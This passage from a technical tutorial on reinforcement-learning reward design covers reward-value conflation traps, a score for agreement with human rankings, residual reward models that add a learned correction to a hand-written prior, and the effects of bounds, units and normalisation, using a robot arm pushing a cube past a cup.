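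Let $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 20$, and suppose the written reward is correct except that it is 1 in the middle state.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 1 |

Training on the written reward therefore produces the worst possible policy. The reward at the goal is 20 times the reward in the middle state, but each visit to the goal requires about a hundred steps of waiting. Any reward above 0.2 in the middle state, which is 1% of the reward at the goal, would have had the same result.

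Marklund and colleagues define the mistake in terms of value. The value $V_*(s)$ of a state is the total reward to expect from there on under the best policy, counted relative to that policy's average. A reward $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta\, V_*$$

for some $c>0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ between 0 (excluded) and 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the reward, which changes nothing in an endless run. The degree of conflation is $\beta$. In the example, the middle state has a value 18.6 higher than the common state because the goal is one step away, and the written reward works out to a $\beta$ of about 0.10. A $\beta$ just above 0.06 would already be enough to trap the program.

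Their theorem shows that no degree of conflation is safe. However small the minimum set for $\beta$, every policy that is best under $\hat r$ has a true average of −1 if $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. The theorem covers only this three-state loop, and they expect that real rewards will rarely fit the exact definition. They suspect the same problem occurs wherever the robot can't return to the rewarding state often but can easily stay in a promising one. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, a program trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

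For the robot arm, the promising state is the hand hovering over the cube. Whether hovering is a trap depends on the reward formula and on what happens after success. The bounded reward from the previous section gives up to 3 per step for the cube's position and up to 1 for the hand's. A hand 5 centimetres from the centre of a cube that is 40 centimetres from the mark earns 0.54 per step, or 27 over 50 steps. Pushing the cube to the mark in four steps earns about 6. If the attempt then continues to step 50 with the cube on the mark, the total rises to 169, far more than hovering earns. If the attempt ends at success, hovering earns more than pushing.

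The plain sum of negative distances doesn't have this problem. Hovering subtracts 0.45 from the total reward at each step, so finishing early avoids further penalties. The risk is that any other early ending avoids them too, including one where the software stops the attempt because the cube has fallen off the table. The engineer therefore has to read the rule for ending an attempt together with the formula. Potential-based shaping also avoids the hovering problem, because it rewards getting closer to the cube and gives hardly any reward for staying there.

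Comparisons may not fix this mistake. Marklund and colleagues show that if people prefer a clip partly because of what seems likely to happen next, a standard reward model can learn the value of each state instead of its reward. If a person picks the clip with the hand nearer the cube because that arm is about to push, they teach the learned correction to reward hovering too.

### Agreement with a person's ranking

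The arithmetic so far covers only behaviour that the engineer thought of. A person who watches recorded attempts can object to things that nobody anticipated. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The person says which attempt is better in a number of pairs, the engineer calculates both returns under the written reward, and the score is

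$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward orders the same way as the person, and $Q$ is the number it orders the opposite way. $X_0$ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Ties matter for distance rewards because the object-to-goal term gives the same return to every attempt in which the cube never moves, so it can't match the preferences of a person who sees differences between those attempts.

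Their worked example is again about driving. A reward ranks a safe trip first, then a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash, then staying parked, then a certain crash. A person would rank staying parked above the gamble. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the score is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. The score gives the one disagreement the same weight as any other, even though it is about whether a car with a 10% chance of crashing should be driven at all.

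A small number of pairs also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the reward agrees with the person on 16 of 20 separate pairs, the score is 0.6, but a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of agreement runs from about 58% to 92%, which rules out chance-level agreement but little else. With 80 agreements out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Christiano's contractors worked fast enough to give 100 answers in under ten minutes, though whole attempts take longer to watch than short clips. Ranking seven attempts from best to worst gives 21 pairs for less work, but the pairs overlap, so they provide less information than 21 separate ones.

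Muslimani and colleagues measured how much the choice of attempts matters in a small grid world, with 54 rewards and a program in place of the person. Scores based on 12 attempts had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores based on 1,200, and 25 attempts raised this to 0.93. They deliberately mixed poor, middling and good attempts from partly trained programs. In the table task, at least one attempt has to hit the cup, or a reward that ignores the cup can get a perfect score. All attempts should start from the same positions, because otherwise a harmless shaping term can change the ranking.

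*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports a less encouraging result for a racing game. On a set of 400 comparisons, the score reliably predicted which rewards would lead to preferred driving only above a certain number of comparisons. The paper's design runs had collected ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the score to help.

Even so, the score seems to help people who design rewards. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then asked another 11 people to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone could see the returns for each pair of clips, and six people also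 saw the score. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other five, with a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points in each group. The people with the score still changed the weights 44 times on average.

### Which disagreements matter

After 16 agreements out of 20, the engineer has four disagreements to look at. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that some errors in a reward do no harm and a few even speed up training. They study language models, which write a whole answer and receive one reward for it. In the simplest version of their theory, training raises the score that determines how often the model gives an answer $y$ at the rate

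$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the answer and $V$ is the average reward over all answers. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a middling one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.82. The middling answer's score then rises 89 times as fast as the best answer's, because the model gives it so much more often. Soon the model gives almost nothing else, and the best answer becomes even rarer than at the start.

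Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough to begin with. A reward that wrongly gives the middling answer the lowest mark removes the delay. Applied to the cube, their categories look like this:

| Error in the written reward | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour scores highest | Pushing through the cup | The robot learns it |
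| Bad behaviour scores in the middle and is easy to find | Resting the hand on the wrong side of the cube | Training gets stuck |
| The score is wrong but below the untrained robot's average | Ranking two ways of shoving the cube off the table | Little |
| The score is wrong for behaviour the robot hardly ever tries | Throwing the cube onto the mark | Little at first |
| Middling, easy behaviour scores too low | No reward for hovering | May help |

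The fourth row needs caution because Shang and colleagues' guarantee for rare behaviour assumes that the behaviour is rare at the start, and it weakens exponentially as training goes on. An untrained arm almost never pushes a cube through a cup, but it will once it has learned to push. The last row doesn't mean the hand-to-object term is bad. Shang and colleagues also show that a middling answer need not hinder training if it resembles the best one. A hand on the far side of the cube only has to push, while a hand on the near side has to back away first.

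In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for following both let it learn both. In some cases, though, partial reward worked and all-or-nothing reward failed. This is more likely with a robot arm that never reaches its target by chance.

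Shang and colleagues also tested a version of the agreement count that does not penalize a disagreement if the worse answers all score below the model's current average. It usually predicted the results of training better than the plain count, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These findings are even weaker evidence about robots, which make hundreds of choices per attempt and are often trained with other algorithms. It is reasonable to use the categories to decide which of the four disagreements to fix first, but they are not a good reason to ignore one that a person feels strongly about.

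### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers train on a reward without checking it first. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 experts write a reward for a small grid world, in which a creature should spend as much time as possible not hungry but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty, but 53% of the experts submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts of the grid.

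The usual cause was that the experts rated how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up over time. One expert gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as a sensible intermediate value between −1 and 1. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, which is the same failure as the hand over the cube.

Tuning a reward by trial and error also fits it to the training algorithm. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a simple algorithm did with them, then changed one of the algorithm's settings, such as how heavily it discounted later rewards, and ranked them again. The new rankings barely correlated with the old ones (0.04 to 0.12). Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted when used with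 some standard algorithm.

This matters for a prior reward because the robot will train on it together with a learned correction. The correction changes the rewards during training, so fine adjustments that suited the prior alone may no longer help. Knox and colleagues accept edits prompted by watching a trained robot if they reflect a better understanding of the task, such as the discovery that there is a cup. The ranking check also calls for restraint, because an engineer who adjusts the weights dozens of times against the same 20 pairs will end up fitting those pairs. It's worth keeping some judgements aside until the formula is final.

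## Adding a learned correction to the written reward

Even a formula that passes these checks may leave out the cup. Cao and colleagues use a neural network as the learned correction $g$. It receives the state $s$, the action $a$ and the value of the prior reward $r^0$, so the combined reward is

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + g\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big).$$

The prior is usually a weighted sum of quantities the engineer can measure, such as the two distances in the pushing task. It can also be a reward that another program learned from demonstrations, as long as that program finishes before the first comparison.

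Giving the network the prior reward $r^0$ as a third input, alongside the state and action it is computed from, saves the network from having to learn the formula itself. A Meta-World state is a list of 39 numbers, and computing a distance from it means picking out the right six, subtracting, squaring and adding. With $r^0$ as an input, the network can halve the prior by outputting $-\tfrac12 r^0$ or reverse its sign by outputting $-2r^0$, both of which are simple functions of a single number.

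### Fitting the sum

Write $R^0(A)$ and $G(A)$ for the sums of the prior reward and the correction over segment $A$. The Bradley-Terry model uses the combined reward, so the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[R^0(A)-R^0(B)]-[G(A)-G(B)]\big)}.$$

The first bracket is a fixed number for each pair. Training changes only the second, and it minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before.

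The software fits the sum of the prior and the correction $g$, rather than $g$ alone, to avoid counting the same knowledge twice. Suppose the prior favours $A$ by 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, and people do choose $A$ 88% of the time. The sum already predicts this with a correction of zero, so no correction is needed. If the software instead fitted $g$ alone to these answers and added the prior afterwards, $g$ would also learn a gap of 2. The combined gap would then be 4, and the predicted probability would be 98%.

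The prior also determines how much the model learns from each answer. When a person chooses $A$, a training step raises $G(A)-G(B)$ in proportion to $1-P(A \succ B)$, the probability that the model gave to the other answer. In the cube example, the distance reward gives the detour a 43% chance, so if a person picks it, the update to the correction is scaled by 0.57. Between 50-step clips of a cube resting 30 cm and 40 cm from the mark, the distance reward gives the nearer cube a 99.3% chance. The update is then scaled by only 0.007 if the person chooses that clip, and by 0.993 if they choose the other. Most of the learning therefore comes from answers that contradict the prior. Answers that agree with it are still useful, because their updates grow again if the correction drifts and starts to spoil a correct prediction.

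### The algorithm

The training loop is PEBBLE's with a few lines changed. The engineer supplies the prior reward, the number $M$ of comparisons per batch and the number $K$ of steps between batches.

1. The software creates the policy, the networks that estimate returns for SAC, and the correction network, all with random weights. It also creates an empty store for comparisons.
2. It skips PEBBLE's phase of unsupervised exploration.
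3. Every $K$ steps, it picks $M$ pairs of segments, asks the person or the scripted teacher which segment in each pair is better, and stores the answers.
4. It trains the correction network in many small steps. Each step uses a random sample of all the comparisons so far and lowers the loss of the combined reward.
5. It goes through the replay buffer and recomputes the reward of every stored step with the new correction.
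6. Between batches, the robot acts according to its current policy. After each action, the software computes the prior reward and then the combined reward.
7. It stores the state, the action, the next state and both rewards in the replay buffer.
8. SAC trains the policy on the buffer, and the loop continues from step 3.

Cao and colleagues used segments of 50 steps and tried batches of 5 to 50 comparisons, at intervals of 5,000 to 20,000 steps.

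The published pseudocode draws the pairs in step 3 from the store of comparisons, which is empty at the beginning. They have to come from the robot's recorded behaviour instead, as they do in PEBBLE. The robot also has to act for a while before the first batch, since there is no longer an exploration phase to fill the buffer.

Relabelling, in step 5, differs slightly from relabelling in PEBBLE. The buffer stores the prior reward separately, so the software only has to rerun the correction network, which saves time if the prior is slow to compute. Suppose the hand hovers over the cube and earns a prior reward of −0.45. An untrained correction might add 0.02, for a stored total of −0.43. After a batch of comparisons, the correction for this step is −0.30, so the software overwrites −0.43 with −0.75 and leaves the −0.45 unchanged. The fixed prior may also make training steadier, because Lee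 and colleagues point out that SAC works badly with a reward that keeps changing, and here only part of the reward changes.

### Leaving out the exploration phase

PEBBLE's exploration phase gives people something to judge in the first clips. The residual reward model relies on the prior for this instead. An arm trained on the hand-to-object term soon moves towards the cube, so the early clips show attempts at least related to the task.

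These clips are also less varied, because they show the behaviour that the prior encourages. An arm trained on the distance reward either pushes the cube straight at the cup or fails to push it. A person comparing the two may well pick the failed attempt, since the cup is still standing, and the correction may then learn to penalise pushing. It needs clips of pushes that miss the cup to learn that hitting the cup is the problem. SAC's bonus for varied actions makes such clips more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

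If the prior contains no information, skipping the exploration phase only hurts performance. With a prior of zero everywhere, the method did slightly worse than PEBBLE at unlocking a door, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the missing exploration. An engineer who doubts the prior could restore the phase, which at PEBBLE's length would take up about 1% of a typical run of the residual model.

### The most probable reward

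Cao and colleagues justify the sum with Bayes' rule. Before anyone has compared anything, the engineer believes that the true reward is probably close to the written one. Suppose the error in each situation follows a Gaussian, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A large variance means little trust in the formula. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward $r$ given the comparisons $\mathcal D$ is

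$$p(r \mid \mathcal D) \propto p(\mathcal D \mid r)\, p(r).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded answers if $r$ is the true reward. The second is the engineer's belief beforehand. Take logarithms and drop the constants, and the most probable reward is the one that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\text{answer}_i \mid r) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{s,a} \big(r(s,a)-r^0(s,a)\big)^2.$$

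The difference $r-r^0$ is the correction $g$. Changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so the software should minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\text{answer}_i \mid r^0+g) \;+\; \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{s,a} g(s,a)^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss of the combined reward, and the second is a penalty on large corrections. Training a correction as part of the combined reward while keeping the correction small therefore amounts to finding the most probable reward given an initial guess and some evidence, which is called maximum a posteriori estimation. The paper gives the penalty for a single number. Summing it over all situations, as here, is the simplest way to extend it to a whole reward function.

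### How many contrary answers it takes

The derivation makes it possible to calculate how stubborn the prior is. Suppose it favours segment $A$ over segment $B$ by $d_0 = 2$, but every person who sees the pair chooses $B$. To keep the calculation simple, treat the gap $d$ between the two segments in the combined reward as the only unknown, with a Gaussian of variance $v$ around $d_0$. After $n$ answers for $B$, the most probable gap maximises

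$$-n \log\big(1+e^{d}\big) - \frac{(d-d_0)^2}{2v}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$d = d_0 - n v \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The fraction is the model's probability that the next person will choose $A$. Each contrary answer therefore lowers the gap in proportion to how wrong the model still is.

With no answers, the gap is 2 and the model gives $A$ a probability of 88%. With a variance of 1, one answer for $B$ lowers the gap to 1.23 and the probability of $A$ to 77%. Four answers for $B$ lower the gap to zero and the probability to 50%, because the fraction is one half when the gap is zero and $2 - 4 \times \tfrac12 = 0$. Ten answers lower the gap to −0.90 and the probability to 29%.

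In general, the model is at even when $d=0$, which requires

$$n = \frac{2 d_0}{v}.$$

The number of answers for $B$ needed to cancel the prior's gap in favor of $A$ is twice that gap divided by the variance. If some people choose $A$, the answers for $B$ must outnumber those for $A$ by this amount.

| Answers for $B$ | Probability of $A$, variance 0.25 | Variance 1 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
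| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 86% | 77% | 50% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 21% |
| 10 | 61% | 29% | 10% |

An engineer who trusts the formula less, and so doubles the standard deviation of its assumed error, needs a quarter as many answers to overrule it. The first few answers also change the predicted probability the most. With a variance of 1, the first four lower the probability of $A$ by 38 percentage points and the next six lower it by 21, because by then the model already assigns a substantial probability to people choosing $B$.

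The variance in this formula is that of the gap between two whole segments, and it depends on how errors at different steps are related. Suppose the written reward is typically off by 0.1 per step. If the errors at the 50 steps of each segment are independent, the gap has a variance of $100 \times 0.1^2 = 1$, as in the example. But the hand and the cube barely move from one step to the next, so a formula that is wrong at one step is probably wrong in the same way at the next. If the error stays the same throughout a segment, the variance is $2 \times (50 \times 0.1)^2 = 50$, and a single contrary answer lowers $A$ from 88% to 9%. A neural network gives similar outputs for similar states, so its corrections are closer to the second case.

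The count also depends on summing the evidence from all the answers. Cao and colleagues define their loss as an average over the comparisons, and their derivation moves from the sum to the average without also dividing the penalty by $N$, the number of comparisons. With this loss as written, ten people who all choose $B$ have the same effect as one, and $A$ stays at 77% however many more people disagree. An implementation that averages the loss should also divide the penalty by $N$.

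### A bound in place of the penalty

In their experiments, Cao and colleagues keep corrections small with a final tanh layer in the correction network, which limits its output to between −1 and 1, instead of the squared penalty. They took this bound from PEBBLE, where Lee and colleagues had added it to make reward learning more stable. PEBBLE bounds the whole reward, but the residual model bounds only the correction, so the prior can be any size.

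In Bayesian terms, the bound makes every correction between −1 and 1 equally plausible and anything larger impossible. In the example with segments $A$ and $B$, nothing then pulls the gap back towards 2. Training on a single answer for $B$ until the loss stopped falling would push the correction towards −1 at every step of $A$ and 1 at every step of $B$. Over 50 steps, that would change the gap by almost 100, from 2 to about −98. The rule of four contrary answers therefore doesn't apply to the published experiments, where one answer can be enough.

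The penalty and the bound differ most in places that no comparison covers. The penalty pulls the correction to zero there, so the combined reward equals the prior. With the bound, the network instead extrapolates from its training data. Suppose no clip has shown the cube in the back corner of the table. If the network has learned to subtract 0.8 near the cup, it may also subtract 0.8 in the corner, only because the corner lies in the same direction from the hand.

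The combined reward still tends to stay somewhat close to the prior. Every prediction includes the prior, so answers that agree with it hardly change the correction. The correction also usually starts near zero, because an untrained network outputs small numbers, and the software trains it for a limited number of steps after each batch. (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set their first correction to exactly zero, and later penalise it on selected trajectories.) Further comparisons can also repair bad extrapolation, but only where the correction is too high. If it is too high in the back corner, the arm will go there for the reward, and the next batch will include clips of it. If it is too low, the arm stays away, so no clip shows the corner and the error can last for the whole run.

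The bound also allows a constant shift, which comparisons between segments of equal length can't detect. All of Cao and colleagues' Meta-World tasks last 500 steps, so a shift makes no difference to them. But if attempts end as soon as the cube reaches the mark, adding 0.9 to every step of the plain sum of distances raises the return for 50 steps of hovering from −22.5 to 22.5, and the return for a four-step push only from −0.8 to 2.8. A penalty on the size of the correction discourages such a shift. If the correction is bounded instead, the engineer should either keep all attempts the same length or subtract the correction's average from it before training the policy.

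### Metres, millimetres and the limit of 2

Because the correction stays between −1 and 1, it can change the difference between two states' rewards by less than 2. If the prior rewards of two states differ by 2 or more, the correction cannot reverse their order, however many comparisons it is trained on. For two segments of $H$ steps, the limit is $2H$.

Over five steps, the correction can change the difference between two scores by up to 10. Whether that is enough to make the detour around the cup score higher than the straight push depends on the units. In metres, the detour scores −0.89 and the straight push −0.60, so the correction can easily make up the difference of 0.29. In millimetres, the scores are −890 and −600, and the correction would have to make up 290. If a person prefers the detour, the loss on that comparison starts at 290, and training can lower it only to a little over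 280. The arm will still knock the cup over, however many people prefer the detour.

Impossible comparisons also make it harder for the network to learn the smaller distinctions it could otherwise learn from the other comparisons. They push its output towards its limits, where the tanh is almost flat. At an output of 0.99, the slope is 0.02, so each training step has a fiftieth of the effect it has near zero.

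| Prior reward | Range from worst to best state | What a correction between −1 and 1 can reorder |
|---|---|---|
| Object-to-goal distance in metres, up to 40 cm | 0.4 | Any two states |
| The same distance in centimetres | 40 | States that differ by less than 2 cm |
| The same distance in millimetres | 400 | States that differ by less than 2 mm |
| GPT-5's walking reward | About 2 | Almost any two states |
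| Meta-World's staged reward for pressing a button | About 10 | States whose rewards differ by less than 2 |

This limit applies even to the example that Cao and colleagues use to explain the method. A car has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, and the prior reward is 10 in the goal area, −1 close to an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The car is supposed to learn everything else, such as driving at a safe speed, from comparisons. A correction between −1 and 1 can make a slow arrival better than a fast one, but it can't make a fast arrival worse than staying outside the goal area for another step, because their prior rewards differ by 10.

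The earlier claim that a prior plus a correction can represent any true reward therefore holds only if the correction is unbounded. With the bound, it depends on the range of the prior. To replace the prior with another reward, the correction has to cancel the prior and add the new reward. The correction can vary by at most 2, so if the prior varies by less than that, the remainder is available for the new reward. This is often enough, because a scaled-down copy of the true reward ranks all behaviour the same way. For example, if the prior runs from −1 to 0, the correction can cancel it and add any reward with a range of 1. This is enough to reverse the prior completely, and in the experiments the method did recover from a prior with its sign flipped.

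A prior can also be too small. If the distance is measured in kilometres, moving the cube all the way to the mark changes the prior by 0.0004 per step. The random output of an untrained correction network varies more than that, so the arm would start with almost no guidance, and it wouldn't have PEBBLE's exploration phase to compensate.

### Choosing the normalisation

Cao and colleagues describe their distance rewards as normalised and write them with a constant in front:

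$$r_1 = -k_1 \lVert o - g \rVert, \qquad r_2 = -k_2 \lVert h - o \rVert,$$

where $h$, $o$ and $g$ are again the positions of hand, object and goal. In the experiments, though, both constants are always 1. The prior is then simply the distance in the simulator's units, which works because distances on a tabletop in metres happen to be a good size for a correction between −1 and 1. An engineer whose tracking software reports millimetres needs constants of 0.001 to get the same prior.

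Dividing each distance by its starting value, as Meta-World's staged reward for the button does, would remove the dependence on units. Both terms would then begin at −1 and end at 0, so their sum would have a range of 2, the most the correction can cancel. Each centimetre of progress would add 0.025 to the reward if the mark started 40 cm away, but 0.1 if it started 10 cm away. That suits an engineer who cares about finishing the task from any starting position. It is less suitable for avoiding the cup, because the prior's reward for going through it would vary with the starting distance even though the harm from knocking it over is the same.

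*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) limits the prior as well as the correction. A language model writes and revises the prior as program code, and a vision-language model compares video clips to train the correction. *CoRe* clips both the prior and the correction to the range from −0.5 to 0.5 and adds them. The clipped prior can differ by at most 1 between two states, and the correction can change that difference by up to 1, so the correction can always at least cancel it.

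However, clipping discards information. If the prior is the negative distance in metres, every position more than 50 cm from the mark gets the same −0.5, so the arm has no guidance until it gets closer. In millimetres, the reward is −0.5 everywhere except within half a millimetre of the mark. A mistake with the units would therefore leave the clipped prior giving no guidance, whereas in Cao and colleagues' version it would produce a prior that the comparisons can't correct. Losing the guidance is less harmful, since people can still teach the task from the beginning. An engineer who knows the size of the table can avoid both problems by choosing the constant before training.

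### When the robot has only a camera

All of these priors require the object's position. Cao and colleagues also built a version for robots that see the object only through a camera. In the simulations, the robot receives 64-by-64-pixel images, and its sensors measure where its hand is and how far the gripper is open. It is also given the object's starting position and the goal's position. The prior can use only these numbers.

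An *encoder* network turns each image into a list of features, which replace the state. The correction receives these features, the action and the value of the prior. The prior's value is no longer redundant, because it comes from the arm's own sensors and carries more exact information than the features. If the image covers a metre of table, one pixel is about 1.6 cm wide, so the features describe the hand's position only roughly.

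One of the two written priors for this version is the distance to the object's starting position, mentioned earlier:

$$r_d = -\lVert h - o_{\text{start}} \rVert.$$

Once the cube moves, this prior works against the task. Suppose the hand touches the cube 5 cm from its centre and pushes it 40 cm to the mark. The hand is now 35 cm from where the cube was, so each step earns −0.35. An arm that stayed at the start, with its hand against the cube, would earn −0.05 per step. Over a 50-step segment, the prior gives the arm that stayed still a total reward 15 higher, and it assigns a probability of about one in three million to a person preferring the finished task.

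The comparisons have to reverse this. By the rule for contrary answers, reversing a gap of 15 with a variance of 1 would take 30 such answers. The bound allows this, because the two states differ by only 0.30 per step. The images also give the correction enough information to tell the two cases apart, since they show whether the cube has moved. The prior is thus right for the first stage of the task but wrong for the second, so the person spends their time on the second.

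The other written prior marks out a region where the hand is allowed to be. The region consists of a rectangle between the hand's starting position and the object's, and another between the object's starting position and the goal. The reward is −1 outside the region and 0 inside it:

$$r_p = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the hand is outside the region} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This prior doesn't start penalizing the arm when the cube moves, because the region includes the route to the goal. But the reward is the same everywhere inside the region, so an arm that stays where it started gets the highest possible reward. In the experiments, this prior helped less than the distance to the starting position did. It could also do harm in the cube example, where the cup stands inside the region, between the cube and the mark, and a detour 15 cm to the side may lead outside it. The arm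 would then get a penalty of 1 for every step of the detour but no penalty for knocking over the cup.

A reward learned from demonstrations can use images, so it can respond to the cube's current position. Cao and colleagues trained one on 100 demonstrations. Such a prior takes the encoder's features as input and only works with the encoder it was trained with, so they carried that encoder over to the new run. The encoder then continues to train along with the policy, so the prior's output for the same image can change even if its own weights don't. The software therefore has to recompute both the prior and the correction when it relabels the buffer. Using a frozen copy of the original encoder for the prior would keep the prior fixed.

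## Other ways to combine the two sources

The residual reward model adds a learned correction to the hand-written reward, or prior, and trains the correction with the prior already included. An engineer can also learn a reward from comparisons alone and add the prior afterwards, or start a reward network from the prior and retrain it. Other methods use the prior only as a hint during training, or treat it as evidence about what its author wanted. The best choice depends on how the prior relates to what people want.

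### Adding a separately learned reward

The simplest alternative trains a reward $r_H$ on the comparisons without the prior, and then trains the robot on

$$r^0 + w\, r_H,$$

where the engineer chooses the weight $w$.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added a learned reward to a hand-written one for a simulated off-road robot that drives to a goal past obstacles. The hand-written reward includes terms for progress, arrival and collisions. People made 350 comparisons between drives with the same start, goal and obstacles, and also marked their reasons, such as a safe distance from obstacles or a shorter path. The researchers trained a reward network on these answers, froze it, normalised both rewards and trained the policy on their sum, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

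With the written reward alone, the robot reached the goal without a collision in 67.5% of attempts. Adding a reward model trained only on people's choices didn't help.

| What the reward model was trained on | Success at weight 0.1 | Success at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% |
| Choices, with a penalty on large or jumpy rewards | 75.0% | 81.7% |
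| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% |

Standard deviations of up to 7 percentage points leave the order of the better variants uncertain, but the first row's poor result is plausible. Comparisons constrain only the sum of rewards over a clip, so the rewards at single steps can vary erratically, and the policy trains on single steps. In a blind test, three people picked the drives from the first row's policy 33% of the time at weight 0.1 and 23% at weight 0.2. Giving the preference model more weight thus seems to have made people like the driving less.

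Adding the prior to a separately trained preference model can give the wrong reward even if the preference model is perfect. Suppose the prior favours segment $A$ over segment $B$ by 2, while people favour $B$ by 1, which means that 73% of them choose $B$. The separate model learns a difference of −1 between $A$ and $B$. If this model has weight 1, the sum is $2-1=1$, so the robot still trains on a reward that favours $A$. The sum favours $B$ only if the weight exceeds 2, and it matches people's preference exactly only at weight 3. A correction trained so that its sum with the prior fits people's preferences learns −3, which gives the right difference, $2-3=-1$.

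| Prior favours | People favour | Prior plus fitted correction | Prior plus separate model, weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ by 2 | $B$ by 1 | $B$ by 1 | $A$ by 1 | $B$ by 1 |
| $A$ by 2 | $A$ by 2 | $A$ by 2 | $A$ by 4 | $A$ by 8 |
| Neither | $B$ by 1 | $B$ by 1 | $B$ by 1 | $B$ by 3 |

No single weight gets all three pairs right. The weight that corrects the first pair makes the reward difference in the second four times too large, because it counts several times what the prior and the people agree on. The robot would then take larger risks to get $A$'s advantage than people would want. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either. With unlimited comparisons, $r_H$ alone would be right, and the prior would be the only source of error.

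The weight also depends on units, as the penalty for touching the cup did. If people favour the detour by 1, the weight has to exceed 0.29 with distances in metres and 29 with distances in centimetres. Normalising both rewards, as Nayak's group did, removes this dependence, but someone still has to choose the weight.

### Comparisons about style

A weighted sum works better when the comparisons concern something the prior doesn't cover at all. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted simulated robot hands to move more like human hands in tasks such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Hands trained on task rewards alone often succeeded, but with twisted or overstretched fingers. Five people watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like one, 1,000 times per round, at 10 to 20 seconds each.

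The reward network received only the hand's joint positions and motor commands over eight frames, or about a third of a second. Without information about the object, it couldn't detect whether the cap had come off, so adding its output to the task reward couldn't count that twice. One network could also serve many tasks, including some it had not been trained on. A correction fitted to each task's own reward would have been harder to reuse. After four rounds, people were 22.3% more likely to prefer the hands' movements than with the original policies.

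Ding and colleagues used the reward

$$\tilde r = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, c\, r_H,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed weight and $c$ is the size of the average task reward, which they track during training. The factor $c$ adapts the style reward to the units of the task reward, but it behaves oddly with a negative distance. An arm that hasn't yet moved the cube averages −0.4 per step, so $c$ is 0.4. Once the arm pushes the cube straight to the mark and leaves it there for the rest of 50 steps, the average is −0.012. The style reward then has about a thirtieth of its original weight, just when the arm has mastered the task and could work on its style. With a task reward that rises from zero, $c$ grows instead.

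A policy trained with a frozen preference model can also drift into behaviour that no clip covered. Nayak's group ran this risk because it collected all the comparisons before training the new policy, using drives by other policies and planners. Ding's group collected new comparisons in each round. Keeping the policy near a reference policy also limits the drift.

### When the two sources compete

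The cup example has one true reward, which the distance formula only partly describes. In other cases, the written reward fully describes something one party wants, and the comparisons describe what another party wants. For example, the written reward for a delivery robot might reflect its owner's wish for parcels to arrive quickly, while the comparisons reflect lobby visitors' wish for the robot to keep away from them.

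In *Aligning Human Preferences with Baseline Objectives in Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2023) treat the two sources as separate objectives. They first train a policy that is optimal for the written reward. People then compare pairs of trajectories, and a reward estimator trained on their answers leads to *Pareto optimal* policies, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. The robot can already do the task when the questions begin, so people can concentrate on how it does the task. Marta and colleagues collected preferences in a user study and used them to train a robot that moves among people.

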